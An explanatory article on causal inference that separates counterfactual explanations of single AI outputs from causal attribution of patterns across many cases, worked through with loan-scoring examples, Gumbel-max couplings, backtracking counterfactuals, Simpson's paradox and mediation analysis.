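# Explaining AI behaviour: counterfactuals for single outcomes and causal attribution for patterns

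## Two kinds of why-question about a system

Counterfactual inference and aggregate causal attribution are two ways of explaining why something happened. Counterfactual inference takes a single past case and works out how it would have gone had something been different. Aggregate causal attribution takes a rate, a gap or a change in outcomes across many cases and assigns it to one or more causes. Answering one kind of why-question often doesn't answer the other. Both methods belong to causal inference, the part of statistics and computer science that deals with the consequences of interventions. People now use both to explain AI systems, such as why a model turned someone down, why a robotaxi crashed or why a chatbot keeps making the same mistake.

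Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and refuses any that score below a cut-off. It refuses an applicant who earns $31,000 a year and owes $9,000 on credit cards. When she asks why, she wants to know what would have had to be different about her application for the bank to approve it. Perhaps the bank would have approved it if she had owed $2,000 less.

Suppose a regulator reviews a year of the same bank's decisions and finds that the model refuses 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 25% of everyone else. The regulator also asks why, but the question is about a gap of 15 percentage points that appears only across many decisions. The model may rely on postcodes, or the group may have lower incomes on average. The $2,000 would explain almost none of the gap. Telling the applicant about postcodes may not help her either, even if she belongs to the group, because the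 model might have refused her for her debt alone wherever she lived.

### Units, models and potential outcomes

A unit is one case, such as an applicant, a car trip or a prompt, at one time and with all its background circumstances. In *Causality*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Imbens and Rubin count the same person at a different time as a different unit, so someone who applies in March and again in June is two units.

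A structural causal model uses equations to describe how each variable gets its value. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition with four parts: the variables the model explains, the background variables U that it does not, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over U. Each function computes a variable's value from its direct causes and some part of U.

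The loan example can be drawn as four boxes labelled job, income, card debt and decision. Arrows run from job to income, and from both income and card debt to decision. Job, income and card debt also each have an arrow coming in from outside the diagram. These arrows represent background noise, which is everything that affects the applicant's finances but that the bank never sees, such as health, luck, family and the local labour market. The decision box has no outside arrow because this model always gives the same answer for the same income and card debt.

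"Noise" is a slightly misleading word here, because nothing about a given unit is random in such a model. Once U has a definite value u, the equations determine every other variable, so the theory can treat a unit as one setting of U. Probabilities are needed because the analyst does not know which value of U the unit has.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with a constant. For example, do(debt = 7,000) sets the applicant's debt to $7,000 regardless of her circumstances. The decision is then recalculated with her job and income unchanged. This differs from looking up people who happen to owe $7,000, because they may also have steadier jobs. The decision that unit u would get under the intervention is called a potential outcome, written Y<sub>x</sub>(u). This notation came from statisticians working on experiments, while the equations originated in econometrics.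 *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) compares the two approaches with a third that uses causal graphs.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or seeing: how often does the bank refuse people with high card debt? The second is intervention, or doing: how often would it refuse people if their debts were set to a lower figure? The third is the counterfactual, or imagining: given that the bank refused this applicant, who owed $9,000, what would it have decided had she owed $7,000?

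The two kinds of why-question can have very different answers even when all the equations are known. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a hypothetical drug. It helps the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have.

At the level of seeing, the drug appears to help, since 74% of the people who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. At the level of doing, it is harmful, since 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% would survive if nobody did. The first comparison is misleading because the drug was going to people who were likely to live anyway. At the third level, about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. A bereaved family asking whether the drug would have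 saved their relative needs something like that last figure, but no clinical trial can measure it directly, because patients who died untreated can't then be given the drug.

Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level up undetermined. For example, experiments can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing to anybody, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and make ill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but the effect on each patient would be different. The theorem still allows higher-level questions to be answered with the help of assumptions about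 the mechanism, and most of the practical work in causal inference consists of finding assumptions that people can defend.

The refused applicant's question is at the third level because it concerns a different outcome, given what actually happened to her. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, computing such a quantity requires a structural model, or at least some known properties of one. The computation has three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

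The regulator's figures of 40% and 25% show only an association. To find out what produces the gap, we need to go to the second level and estimate what the two rates would be if the model ignored postcodes. The bank could do this by sending a random half of its applications to a version of the model that doesn't use them. The attributable fraction relies on the same sort of comparison. It is the share of outcomes among exposed cases in excess of what would have occurred without the exposure.

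### Only one outcome per unit

With two possible treatments, 1 and 0, the effect on a single unit is

Y<sub>1</sub>(u) − Y<sub>0</sub>(u)

and the average treatment effect over a population is

E[Y<sub>1</sub> − Y<sub>0</sub>] = E[Y<sub>1</sub>] − E[Y<sub>0</sub>].

The first of these faces the problem that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland's example is a child who spends fourth grade on an experimental arithmetic course. We can observe her test score at the end of the year, but we can never observe the score she would have had after the ordinary course.

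The second formula avoids this problem because an average of differences equals a difference of averages, so some children can supply E[Y<sub>1</sub>] and others E[Y<sub>0</sub>]. If chance decides who gets which course, the two groups are comparable and the difference between their mean scores estimates the average effect. But this doesn't reveal the effect on each child. Where individual effects vary a lot, Holland warns, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit you care about, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". The average applies to everyone only if the effect is the same for everyone. Researchers can partly check that assumption by estimating the effect separately in subgroups. If the estimates truly differ, the assumption is false, but agreement between them doesn't prove it true.

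Holland recounts a 1935 meeting of the Royal Statistical Society at which Jerzy Neyman and R. A. Fisher argued over this distinction in field trials of crops. Fisher took "no effect" to mean no difference on any plot, while Neyman took it to mean no difference on average and thought the question about single plots "uninteresting and academic". Neyman's attitude is reasonable enough for someone choosing a fertiliser for the whole farm, but it would not satisfy the owner of one ruined plot or the applicant with the refusal letter.

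Philosophers draw much the same distinction between token causation, which relates particular events ("the drought caused the famine"), and type causation, which relates kinds of event ("drowsy driving causes crashes"). *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives both examples, along with cases where only one kind of claim holds. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole, hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. Some philosophers treat type claims as generalisations over token claims, others think a token claim holds because of some wider regularity, and Ellery Eells analysed each separately. On any of these views, a mistyped digit can cause one refusal even if mistyped digits explain no noticeable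 part of a bank's refusal rate.

Statisticians usually distinguish between the "effects of causes" (what a treatment does) and the "causes of effects" (what brought about an outcome). Holland wanted statistics to concentrate on the first. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), Dawid and Musio argue that we can study the effects of causes without counterfactuals, but that we need them to identify the causes of an effect in an individual case.

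The regulator's question fits these pairs badly because it concerns a type of outcome but works backwards from the effect. Gelman and Imbens, in *Why ask Why?*, sensibly treat the search for causes as a way to generate hypotheses and check models. A backward question is then answered by a set of forward questions about the effects of possible causes. For example, someone puzzled by the gap might suspect the postcode and then estimate its effect.

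### Explaining an output and explaining an event

So far "outcome" has meant both a model's output and what happens in the world, and the two need separating. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare how researchers use counterfactuals in causal inference and in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' outputs intelligible. Researchers in causal inference choose a change and estimate its effect, usually as an average over a sample. In explainable AI, they choose a different prediction and search for a change that would produce it for one person.

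Their hiring example contrasts a question about a pattern, "does race affect the probability of being invited to a job interview?", with an explanation of a single outcome. The explanation tells a candidate that if their résumé had mentioned Python and AI, the model would have predicted an invitation instead of a rejection. This can be true of the model even if knowing Python makes no difference to how well anyone does the job, because the model learned correlations in its training data and the counterfactual describes how the model uses them.

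The fundamental problem is also much less serious for outputs. Holland discusses a person who flicks a light switch and believes they know what the room is like with the switch on and what it would have been like with it off. This belief assumes that the response doesn't depend on when the switch is flicked (temporal stability) and that flicking it once doesn't change what happens the next time (causal transience). The belief is less justified if the light has been flickering all evening.

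Stored software usually meets both conditions better than household wiring does. An engineer can load the bank's model, enter the applicant's file with $9,000 of debt, enter it again with $7,000, and read both decisions. The second run is a new unit by Imbens and Rubin's definition, but the engineer can also rerun the original file unchanged and see whether the refusal comes back. That is a stronger check than the fourth-grader's teachers could make. A fully deterministic relation is one of the exceptions to the hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an output that copies its input, where experiments settle every counterfactual.

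According to Shmueli and colleagues, counterfactual explanation methods assume that the model is given, deterministic and reproducible. A rerun no longer repeats the same case if the bank has since retrained the model, if the program draws random numbers that nobody saved, or if it looks up outside data that have changed.

None of this helps with questions about the world. Suppose the bank had granted the loan and the applicant had defaulted. Would she have repaid at a lower interest rate? The answer depends on the job she lost, the car that broke down and what she would have done with an extra $40 a month, and nobody can return her to the day she signed. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the obstacle formally. Nobody can estimate an effect for a single unit because U, the background factors, is unobserved, so the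 paper averages over the units that fit the observed facts. The result is often a probability, such as the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome that followed a cause would not have occurred without it.

The regulator's gap raises the question of whether belonging to an ethnic group can be a cause at all, and keeping output and event apart also helps here. Holland thought it could not, because a cause must be something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, and changing a person's race or gender would make them a different unit. Bareinboim and colleagues, however, treat "what if they had a different gender?" as an ordinary third-level question. The matter is easier to settle for the model's output. If the application form has a field for ethnicity, anyone with access can change the entry and see what happens to the score. This tests only how the program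 uses that field. It does not show how the applicant's life, and so her income and address, would have differed had she belonged to another group, and a model with no such field can still produce the whole gap through postcodes.

### Rather than what?

A why-question also needs a contrast, which people usually leave unstated. Lee and colleagues ask why the US economy is growing at 2%. Someone who expected 5% wants to know what is holding growth back, while someone comparing it with a shrinking economy elsewhere wants to know what is keeping it up.

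Causes need a contrast as well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Paul smokes a pack a day and gets lung cancer. Smoking a pack a day rather than nothing is a cause of his cancer, but smoking a pack a day rather than two packs is not. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer therefore gives causal claims the four-place form "*c* rather than *c\** caused *e* rather than *e\**". Holland reached a similar view from statistics, that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. His formula Y<sub>1</sub>(u) − Y<sub>0</sub>(u) requires such a contrast, because nobody can calculate it without deciding what 0 stands for.

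Listeners supply their own contrast when an explanation leaves it out. In Stanford HAI's interview *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg explains that people take "A caused B" to mean that without A there would have been no B. So an applicant who reads "refused because of card debt" may conclude that she has to clear all $9,000, even though paying off $2,000 would have been enough. Paying off $500 would not have been.

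The answer to a why-question can change with the alternative the outcome is compared to. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the answer is her debt. If the bank sends borderline cases to a loan officer and she asks why it didn't send hers, the answer is how far her score fell below the cut-off. If the regulator asks why the group's refusal rate is 40% when everyone else's is 25%, the answer may be postcodes. If the regulator asks why the group's rate rose to 40% from 30% last year, the answer may be that the bank raised its cut-off for everybody in January.

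## How a counterfactual is computed for one case

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. The first, abduction, is to work out the background noise of a particular case from what happened in it. The second, action, is to intervene on one variable. The third, prediction, is to recalculate whatever depends on that variable, keeping the noise the same. Without abduction, the result would describe cases in general instead of this one.

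### One applicant, four scores

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and savings alone, both in thousands of dollars:

savings = 0.5 × income + U

score = income + 2 × savings

The bank approves anyone who scores 75 or more. The first equation describes how people's savings depend on their income and on U, which stands for everything else that affects savings, such as rent, illness and help from parents. U averages zero across the population. The second equation is the bank's own formula and has no noise term.

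An applicant earns 40 and has saved 10, so she scores 60 and the bank refuses her. Would the bank have approved her if she had earned 50?

For abduction, we put her figures into the first equation. Half of her income of 40 is 20, but her savings are 10, so her U is −10. For action, we replace whatever determined her income with income = 50. For prediction, we recompute both equations with U still at −10. Her savings become 25 − 10 = 15 and her score becomes 50 + 2 × 15 = 80, so the bank would have approved her.

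Two other calculations also set income to 50, and they give different scores.

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Income 40, savings 10 | What did she score? |
| 80 | Income 50, U = −10, so savings 15 | What would she have scored had she earned 50 and saved accordingly? |
| 70 | Income 50, savings held at 10 | What would she have scored had she earned 50 but saved no more than she did? |
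| 100 | Income 50 for everyone, average U = 0, so average savings 25 | What would the average score be if everyone earned 50? |

Both numbers are correct, even though the 80 means approval and the 70 means refusal. Computing the 70 requires only the bank's formula, so anyone with access to the software can get it by changing one entry on the form. Computing the 80 also requires the savings equation, which can't be confirmed from the software. The 70 is the better guide if the applicant gets a raise on Monday and reapplies on Tuesday, because her savings will still be 10. The 80 is the better guide if she is thinking of a better-paid career that she turned down years ago. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) makes a similar point about advice. Advice to earn $5,000 more predicts the bank's decision correctly only if it allows for the effect of the extra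 income on things like savings.

The 100 is a population figure at the level of intervention. A bank could use it to plan for a general rise in wages, but it overstates this applicant's score by 20 points because she saves less than most people on her income. It may also differ from the average score of people who already earn 50, because they may be unusually careful with money.

Suppose each extra dollar of income added *s* dollars to her savings, instead of the 0.5 in the savings equation. The three steps would then give her a score of 70 + 20*s*, so she would pass for any *s* of at least 0.25. Even if the 0.5 is quite wrong, the bank can still conclude that she would have been approved, as long as it is confident that she would have saved at least a quarter of the extra money.

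Abduction gave a single value of U because both her income and her savings were on file. Often the evidence only narrows U to a range. Suppose the bank has lost her savings figure and knows only that she earned 40 and scored below 75. Then her savings were below 17.5 and her U was below −2.5. With an income of 50, she would pass if her U were at least −12.5. If U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, about 74% of the people who fit her record would have passed, compared with 89% of the whole population at that income. The counterfactual is now a probability, and it is lower than the population figure because the refusal is evidence that she saves little.

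Engineers use the same procedure on machines. *CADET* (Iqbal, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that looks for the settings that make a computer system slow. For example, it estimates how likely it is that a slow run would have been faster if one memory setting had been 66% instead of 33%, with the other circumstances unchanged. The tool then tries its suggested repair on the real system and, if the fault persists, adds the result to its data and starts again. This tests whether the repair works now, which is what the engineer needs, but it can't confirm how the original run would have gone.

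### Systems that use chance

Many AI systems draw random numbers when they produce an output. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a certain input with probability 0.6 and to a changed version of that input with probability 0.5. On one occasion it received the original input and answered "yes". Would it still have answered "yes" on that occasion if it had received the changed input instead?

A counterfactual for a single run has to use the fact that this run came out "yes". Running the changed input many times with fresh random numbers, as people often do with language models, ignores that fact. About half the answers will be "yes", but that 0.5 only estimates how often the model outputs "yes" for the changed input. The same problem appears even when the input is unchanged. With the same input and the same random numbers, this run would certainly have produced "yes" again, whereas resampling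 with fresh random numbers gives a probability of 0.6.

To answer the question about this run, we need to know how its random draw would have behaved under the other input. This relation between the noise in the two situations is called a coupling. Let *a* be the probability that a draw gives "yes" to both inputs. The other possibilities follow from the two known rates:

- "yes" to the original and "no" to the changed input: 0.6 − *a*
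- "no" to the original and "yes" to the changed input: 0.5 − *a*
- "no" to both: *a* − 0.1

None of these can be negative, so *a* must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The run's output was "yes", which has probability 0.6, so the probability that it would still have been "yes" is *a*/0.6, which is between 0.17 and 0.83.

Simple programs can reach both ends of the range. Each program draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" to the original input if the number is below 0.6. For the changed input, one program answers "yes" if the same number is below 0.5, and another answers "yes" if it is above 0.5. A third ignores the first number and draws a new one.

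| Rule for the changed input | "Yes" to both | "Yes" then "no" | "No" then "yes" | "No" to both | Chance this run would still say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" above 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| New draw | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.83 |

All three programs say "yes" 60% of the time to one input and 50% of the time to the other, so a user who couldn't see the random numbers could never tell the programs apart, however often they ran them. If the developer has kept the code and the random numbers, the coupling is a fact about the software, and an engineer can find out what this run would have done. Otherwise, somebody has to choose a coupling.

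For yes-or-no outcomes, a common assumption is monotonicity, which means that if a change makes "yes" less likely overall, it never turns a "no" into a "yes" in any single case. This sets the third column of figures to zero and gives 0.83. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for a similar rule for outcomes with more than two categories, such as the next state of a patient in intensive care.

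They use an example with four categories to show why one is needed. An intervention changes the categories' probabilities from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The observed outcome is category 2. A program could lay the categories end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and pick whichever one a random number falls in. With the categories in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the counterfactual outcome is category 3. With 3 and 4 swapped, it is category 4. The first answer is strange because the outcome moves from 2 to 3 even though the intervention made category 3 less likely and left category 2 as likely as before.

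Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can change to another category only if that category's probability has risen relative to the observed category's. In the example, the probability of category 4 more than doubled while that of category 2 stayed the same, so the outcome could have moved from 2 to 4 but not to 3. With only two categories, stability implies monotonicity.

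The Gumbel-max method draws outcomes in a way that meets this condition. For each category, it draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and converts it to *g* = −log(−log *u*), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It then adds *g* to the logarithm of the category's probability and picks the category with the largest total. This picks each category with exactly its given probability. To compute a counterfactual, we keep the values of *g*, put in the new probabilities and see which category has the largest total.

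Suppose *g* was 0.2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". With the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals were −0.31 and −0.42, so the model output "yes". With both probabilities at 0.5, the totals are −0.49 and −0.19, so it would have output "no". Usually nobody knows the values of *g*, so the analyst draws many sets and keeps only those that would have produced the observed output. In the yes-or-no example, 83% of the remaining sets still give "yes" after the probabilities change. In the four-category example, the outcome stays at category 2 with probability 0.77 and moves to category 4 with probability 0.23.

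The rationale is that each category keeps the same random draw, so another category can replace the observed one only if the change helps that category more. This is a sensible default when a change pushes every case the same way, but a poor one when it helps some cases and harms others, like a drug that cures some patients and makes others ill. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone can't distinguish their mechanism from any other with the same probabilities. They knew of no other mechanism that met the stability condition and could reproduce any distribution, but they had not proved that none existed.

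The researchers tested the method on a simulated sepsis ward. A near-optimal doctor treated 1,000 simulated patients, and the researchers trained a treatment policy on the records after hiding each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the doctor, although it was much worse. The researchers then computed what would have happened to each patient under the new policy. According to the model, about 10% of the patients had died under the doctor's care but would probably have lived under the new policy.

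One of these patients had dangerously low glucose when the new policy would have stopped all treatment. The model couldn't take glucose into account, so it predicted a quick discharge. Here the counterfactuals were badly wrong, and their average was as over-optimistic as the standard methods' estimates. They were still useful because they pointed to particular patients whose charts a doctor could check, which an average score for the policy could not do.

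### What data and experiments leave open

The three programs in the table above give the same results for every experiment but different counterfactual answers for the single run. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that this is normal, and Lee and colleagues describe structural causal models as "almost never identifiable from data".

Models without a random number generator have the same problem, because unmeasured factors can act as the noise. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give an example with one cause T, set by a fair coin toss, and noise U spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both of their models, Y = U when T is 1. When T is 0, the first model has Y = U − 1 and the second has Y = −U. Both models spread Y evenly between −1 and 0 when T is 0, so the data look identical.

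Suppose that in one case T was 0 and Y was −0.9, and we want to know what Y would have been had T been 1. In the first model, U must have been 0.1, so Y would have been 0.1. In the second, U must have been 0.9, so Y would have been 0.9. The models give different answers even though they have the same causal diagram and no hidden common cause. More data wouldn't help us decide between them.

We can do the same to the savings equation. Suppose the sign of the noise flips above an income of 45, so that savings = 0.5 × income − U. If U is symmetric around zero, the spread of savings at every income stays the same. But our applicant, with her U of −10, would now have saved 35 on an income of 50 and scored 120 instead of 80. This version is hard to believe because it implies that poor savers become excellent ones once they earn more than 45. But we reject it because of what we believe about people,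 since the bank's records fit both equations equally well.

A more believable alternative does change the decision. The 0.5 might be an average over people who would save all of any extra income and people who would save none. A trial that gave random applicants more money would find an average effect of 0.5 whether the applicants were such a mix or each saved half. At an income of 50, our applicant would score 90 if she saved all of the extra income and 70 if she saved none.

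*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides earlier work on which assumptions determine a counterfactual into two approaches. Some researchers restrict the causal structure, meaning which variables affect which, and others restrict the mechanisms, meaning the form of the equations. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman take the second approach. They prove that counterfactuals are determined if the noise is a single number, the outcome varies smoothly, and more noise always means a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other causes. Under these conditions everyone keeps their rank, so a person who saves less than 90% of people on her present income would, on a higher income, save less than 90% of people on that income. The original savings equation meets the conditions because it adds U to half of income.

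Using a single number for the noise is the weak point, because rent, health and family help are different things and may matter differently at different incomes. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the noise has two or more dimensions, the data can't determine counterfactuals in general. For example, if each person's two noise values are plotted as a point and the points form a round cloud, rotating the cloud moves each person but leaves its shape the same. A second model could rotate the cloud for high incomes only. It would fit the data just as well but produce different estimates of what a particular low earner would have saved on a high income.

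They therefore suggest measuring how bad the problem is. After training one model, they train a second to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first model's. In a test where the data should in theory determine the counterfactuals, the second model's fit got worse as soon as its counterfactuals began to differ. In another, with two-dimensional noise, the fit stayed good until the difference between the two models' counterfactuals was about as large as the typical difference between an actual outcome and its counterfactual. At that point the learned model is of little use for single cases, however well it predicts. The check depends on the assumptions built into both models, so a small difference is reassuring only to someone who accepts them.

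### When small errors grow

Even with the right equations, abduction can go wrong because measurements are imprecise. This hardly matters for the loan applicant. If her savings were really 10.1, her counterfactual score would be 80.2. But in a process with many steps, where each state feeds into the next, a tiny error may grow.

In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on three simulated systems. Two of them, the Lorenz system (a simple model of air rising and sinking in the atmosphere) and the Rössler system, are chaotic, so very small differences at the start lead to very different results later. The third was logistic growth, in which a population expands and then levels off.

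The researchers ran each system with known parameters, disturbed it randomly at every step and recorded noisy measurements. They then estimated the true path and the parameters from those measurements alone. Their method kept 200 guesses at the parameters, with 200 guesses at the state for each, and gave more weight to the guesses that fitted the measurements.

The researchers first recovered the noise (abduction) by taking the difference between where the system appeared to have moved at each step and where the equations would have taken it. They then changed the starting point (action), shifting one coordinate by 0.0001 in the chaotic systems and raising the starting population from 10 to 20 in the third system. Finally, they ran the equations forward from the new starting point with the recovered noise (prediction). They did this with the true parameters, with their best estimates, and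 with values sampled from the range that was plausible given the data.

In the Lorenz system, the computed counterfactual diverged from the reference path at around step 500 with the true parameters, step 300 with the estimated ones and step 10 with the sampled ones. The Rössler counterfactual also diverged from its reference path. The logistic growth counterfactual stayed close to its reference path despite a much bigger change to its starting point, though the sampled parameters spread the results out somewhat.

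The estimates of what actually happened were good throughout, even in the chaotic systems, because new measurements kept correcting them. There are no measurements of a path that never happened, so a model that reproduces the recorded history well may still be unreliable about the alternative.

The step-500 figure is harder to interpret because Aalaila and colleagues computed the reference path with no random disturbances, whereas a counterfactual in Pearl's sense would keep the disturbances that really occurred. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the reference path. The comparison between the three sets of parameters is more reliable, since all three were measured against the same reference, and it suggests that modest uncertainty about parameters can ruin a long counterfactual almost at once. The researchers also knew the exact form of the equations and of the noise, which made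 accurate counterfactuals easier to compute.

### Changing the background instead of the laws

The counterfactuals so far keep the background noise and override an equation. The equations and the noise together determine everything that happens, so a different event requires a change to one or the other. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the equations and supposes that the noise was different.

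Philosophers have mostly preferred the first option. David Lewis described the override as a "small miracle", and Judea Pearl expressed the same idea in equations, as interventions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the second option a general mathematical form within structural causal models.

We can also ask what would have happened to the same loan applicant had her savings been 15 instead of 10. An intervention adds 5 to her savings and leaves her income at 40, so she scores 70 and the bank refuses her. If we backtrack, we have to explain how she came to have 15, and the savings equation allows many explanations. Perhaps her income was still 40 and her U was −5, which again gives 70. Perhaps her U was still −10 and her income was 50, which gives 80 and approval. Or perhaps both differed, with an income of 45 and a U of −7.5, which gives exactly 75, just enough for approval.

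To choose between these, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a measure of how close each alternative background is to the actual one, and the answer depends on that measure. If income and U typically vary by the same amount, the closest background has an income of 42 and a U of −6, so she scores 72 and the bank refuses her. If income typically varies twice as much as U, the closest background is the one with an income of 45, and the bank approves her.

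The two conventions sometimes agree. If we ask about an income of 50, both give a score of 80, because nothing in this model affects income except its own noise. They can give different scores when something that causes the changed variable also affects the outcome by another route. Income does this here, since it raises savings and also counts directly towards the score.

The two methods can disagree much more sharply. In an example that von Kügelgen and colleagues take from Pearl, a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. We want to know what would have happened if the first rifleman had not fired. An intervention changes only his action, as if his gun had jammed or he had disobeyed, so the second rifleman still fires and the prisoner still dies. Backtracking assumes that the first rifleman always follows the signal, so he could have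 held his fire only if the captain had given no signal because the court had given no order. In that case neither rifleman fires and the prisoner lives.

Ordinary speakers use both readings. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to backtrack when asked what would have caused the imagined event, and mostly don't when asked about its effects. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians backtrack too, because they want a plausible route to the alternative they are imagining.

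The choice between intervention and backtracking should depend on what the answer is for. If the applicant's sister offers to give her $5,000, she needs the intervention, under which she would still be refused. A loan officer who thinks "someone with 15 in savings would probably be earning more" is backtracking. That may be a good inference about applicants, but it would be a mistake to tell her on that basis that the gift will get her the loan. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend interventions for advice on what to do, and think backtracking is promising for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision.

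Backtracking also requires less information from the model, since it uses only which outcomes go with which background conditions. Two models whose arrows point in opposite directions can therefore give the same answers. This makes backtracking counterfactuals easier to learn from data, but they can't show which variable causes which. Backtracking also leaves some questions without an answer. For example, if the equations make two quantities always equal, it can't be used to work out what would happen if they differed, because no change to the background can make them differ.

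*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies backtracking counterfactuals to images. In one of its datasets of handwritten digits, thicker strokes tend to be brighter. To show what a digit would have looked like had it been brighter, the method searches for the smallest change in the causal model's background noise that makes the digit brighter, and the resulting digit is also thicker. An intervention on brightness alone would leave the thickness unchanged. The backtracked image looks more like a real digit from the dataset, but a viewer can't tell from it what brightness does on its own.

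Backtracking can also change what counts as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had thrown and Billy hadn't, the bottle would still have broken. But if the closest alternative in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which Suzy doesn't either, the bottle would have survived, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage even though his rock never touched the bottle.

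## How a pattern of outcomes is attributed to a cause

To attribute a pattern of outcomes to a cause, analysts need to know how often the same outcomes would have occurred without it. They estimate that rate from cases that didn't have the cause. Unless the cause was assigned at random, they also have to adjust for confounders, which are factors that affect both whether a case has the cause and how it turns out.

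### How a mix of cases can reverse a comparison

Suppose a company runs an old and a new version of an AI assistant side by side, and its staff send most of the hard requests to the new one.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 24 of 800 failed (3%) | 4 of 200 failed (2%) |
| Hard requests | 30 of 200 failed (15%) | 80 of 800 failed (10%) |
| All requests | 54 of 1,000 failed (5.4%) | 84 of 1,000 failed (8.4%) |

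The new version fails less often on both easy and hard requests, yet more often overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 80% of the new version's requests are hard, compared with 20% of the old version's.

To adjust for this, we can apply each version's failure rates to the same mix of requests. Half of the 2,000 requests were hard, and on that mix the old version would fail 9% of the time and the new version 6%. The new version's failure rate is therefore 3 points lower after the adjustment, although it was 3 points higher in the raw figures.

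The adjustment works only if the requests within each row are alike. If staff also gave the new version the hardest requests in each row, the adjusted figures would still make it look worse than it is. Assigning requests to the two versions at random would solve this, because it balances even the differences that nobody recorded.

Adjusting can also be a mistake. Suppose the company had instead assigned each user a version at random, and people with the new version found that it could do more and began to bring it harder requests. The table could look the same, but difficulty would now be a consequence of the version, and giving people the new version really would raise the failure rate by 3 points. The counts are consistent with both explanations, so we have to find out why the new version got more of the hard requests.

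### Average effects and excess cases

In the first story, where staff chose who got what, the average treatment effect of switching to the new version is −3 points. The average effect within a subgroup is

E[Y<sub>1</sub> − Y<sub>0</sub> | Z = z]

where Z is the type of request. This is −1 point for easy requests and −5 points for hard ones. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by how common each type is. With three easy requests for every hard one it would be −2 points instead of −3, so two companies could get different average effects from the same software.

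The formula for the attributable fraction is

(risk with the cause − risk without it) / risk with the cause.

If we treat the old version as the cause, the adjusted risks imply that a third of its failures, (9 − 6)/9, are in excess of what the new version would have produced. The fraction is also a third for easy requests, (3 − 2)/3, and for hard requests, (15 − 10)/15. The fractions don't show that the old version causes five times as many extra failures per hard request as per easy one.

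The formula gives an accurate result only if the two risks put into it are accurate. The raw rates would give (5.4 − 8.4)/5.4, or about −56%, which would wrongly suggest that the old version prevented failures. Even a correct fraction measures excess failures across a group, so it can differ from the probability of necessity for a single failure.

### Direct and mediated effects

In the second story, the new version handles each type of request better but also attracts harder requests, and both changes affect the failure rate. Mediation analysis splits the total effect of 3 points into a direct part and a part that works through a mediator (an intermediate variable), which here is request difficulty.

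The direct effect is the change in failure rate from switching to the new version while keeping the requests that the old one would have received, of which 20% are hard. The new version would fail on 3.6% of them, compared with 5.4% for the old version, so the direct effect is −1.8 percentage points. The mediated effect is the change from keeping the old version but giving it the harder requests that the new one attracts. Its failure rate would rise from 5.4% to 12.6%, so the mediated effect is +7.2 percentage points.

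These add up to 5.4 points, not the total effect of 3, because hard requests do less damage to the new version than to the old one. Measured with the new version in place, the mediated part is 8.4 − 3.6 = 4.8 points, and −1.8 + 4.8 gives exactly 3. An exact split therefore has to measure one part with the other already changed. This problem doesn't arise in a linear model, where the effects add.

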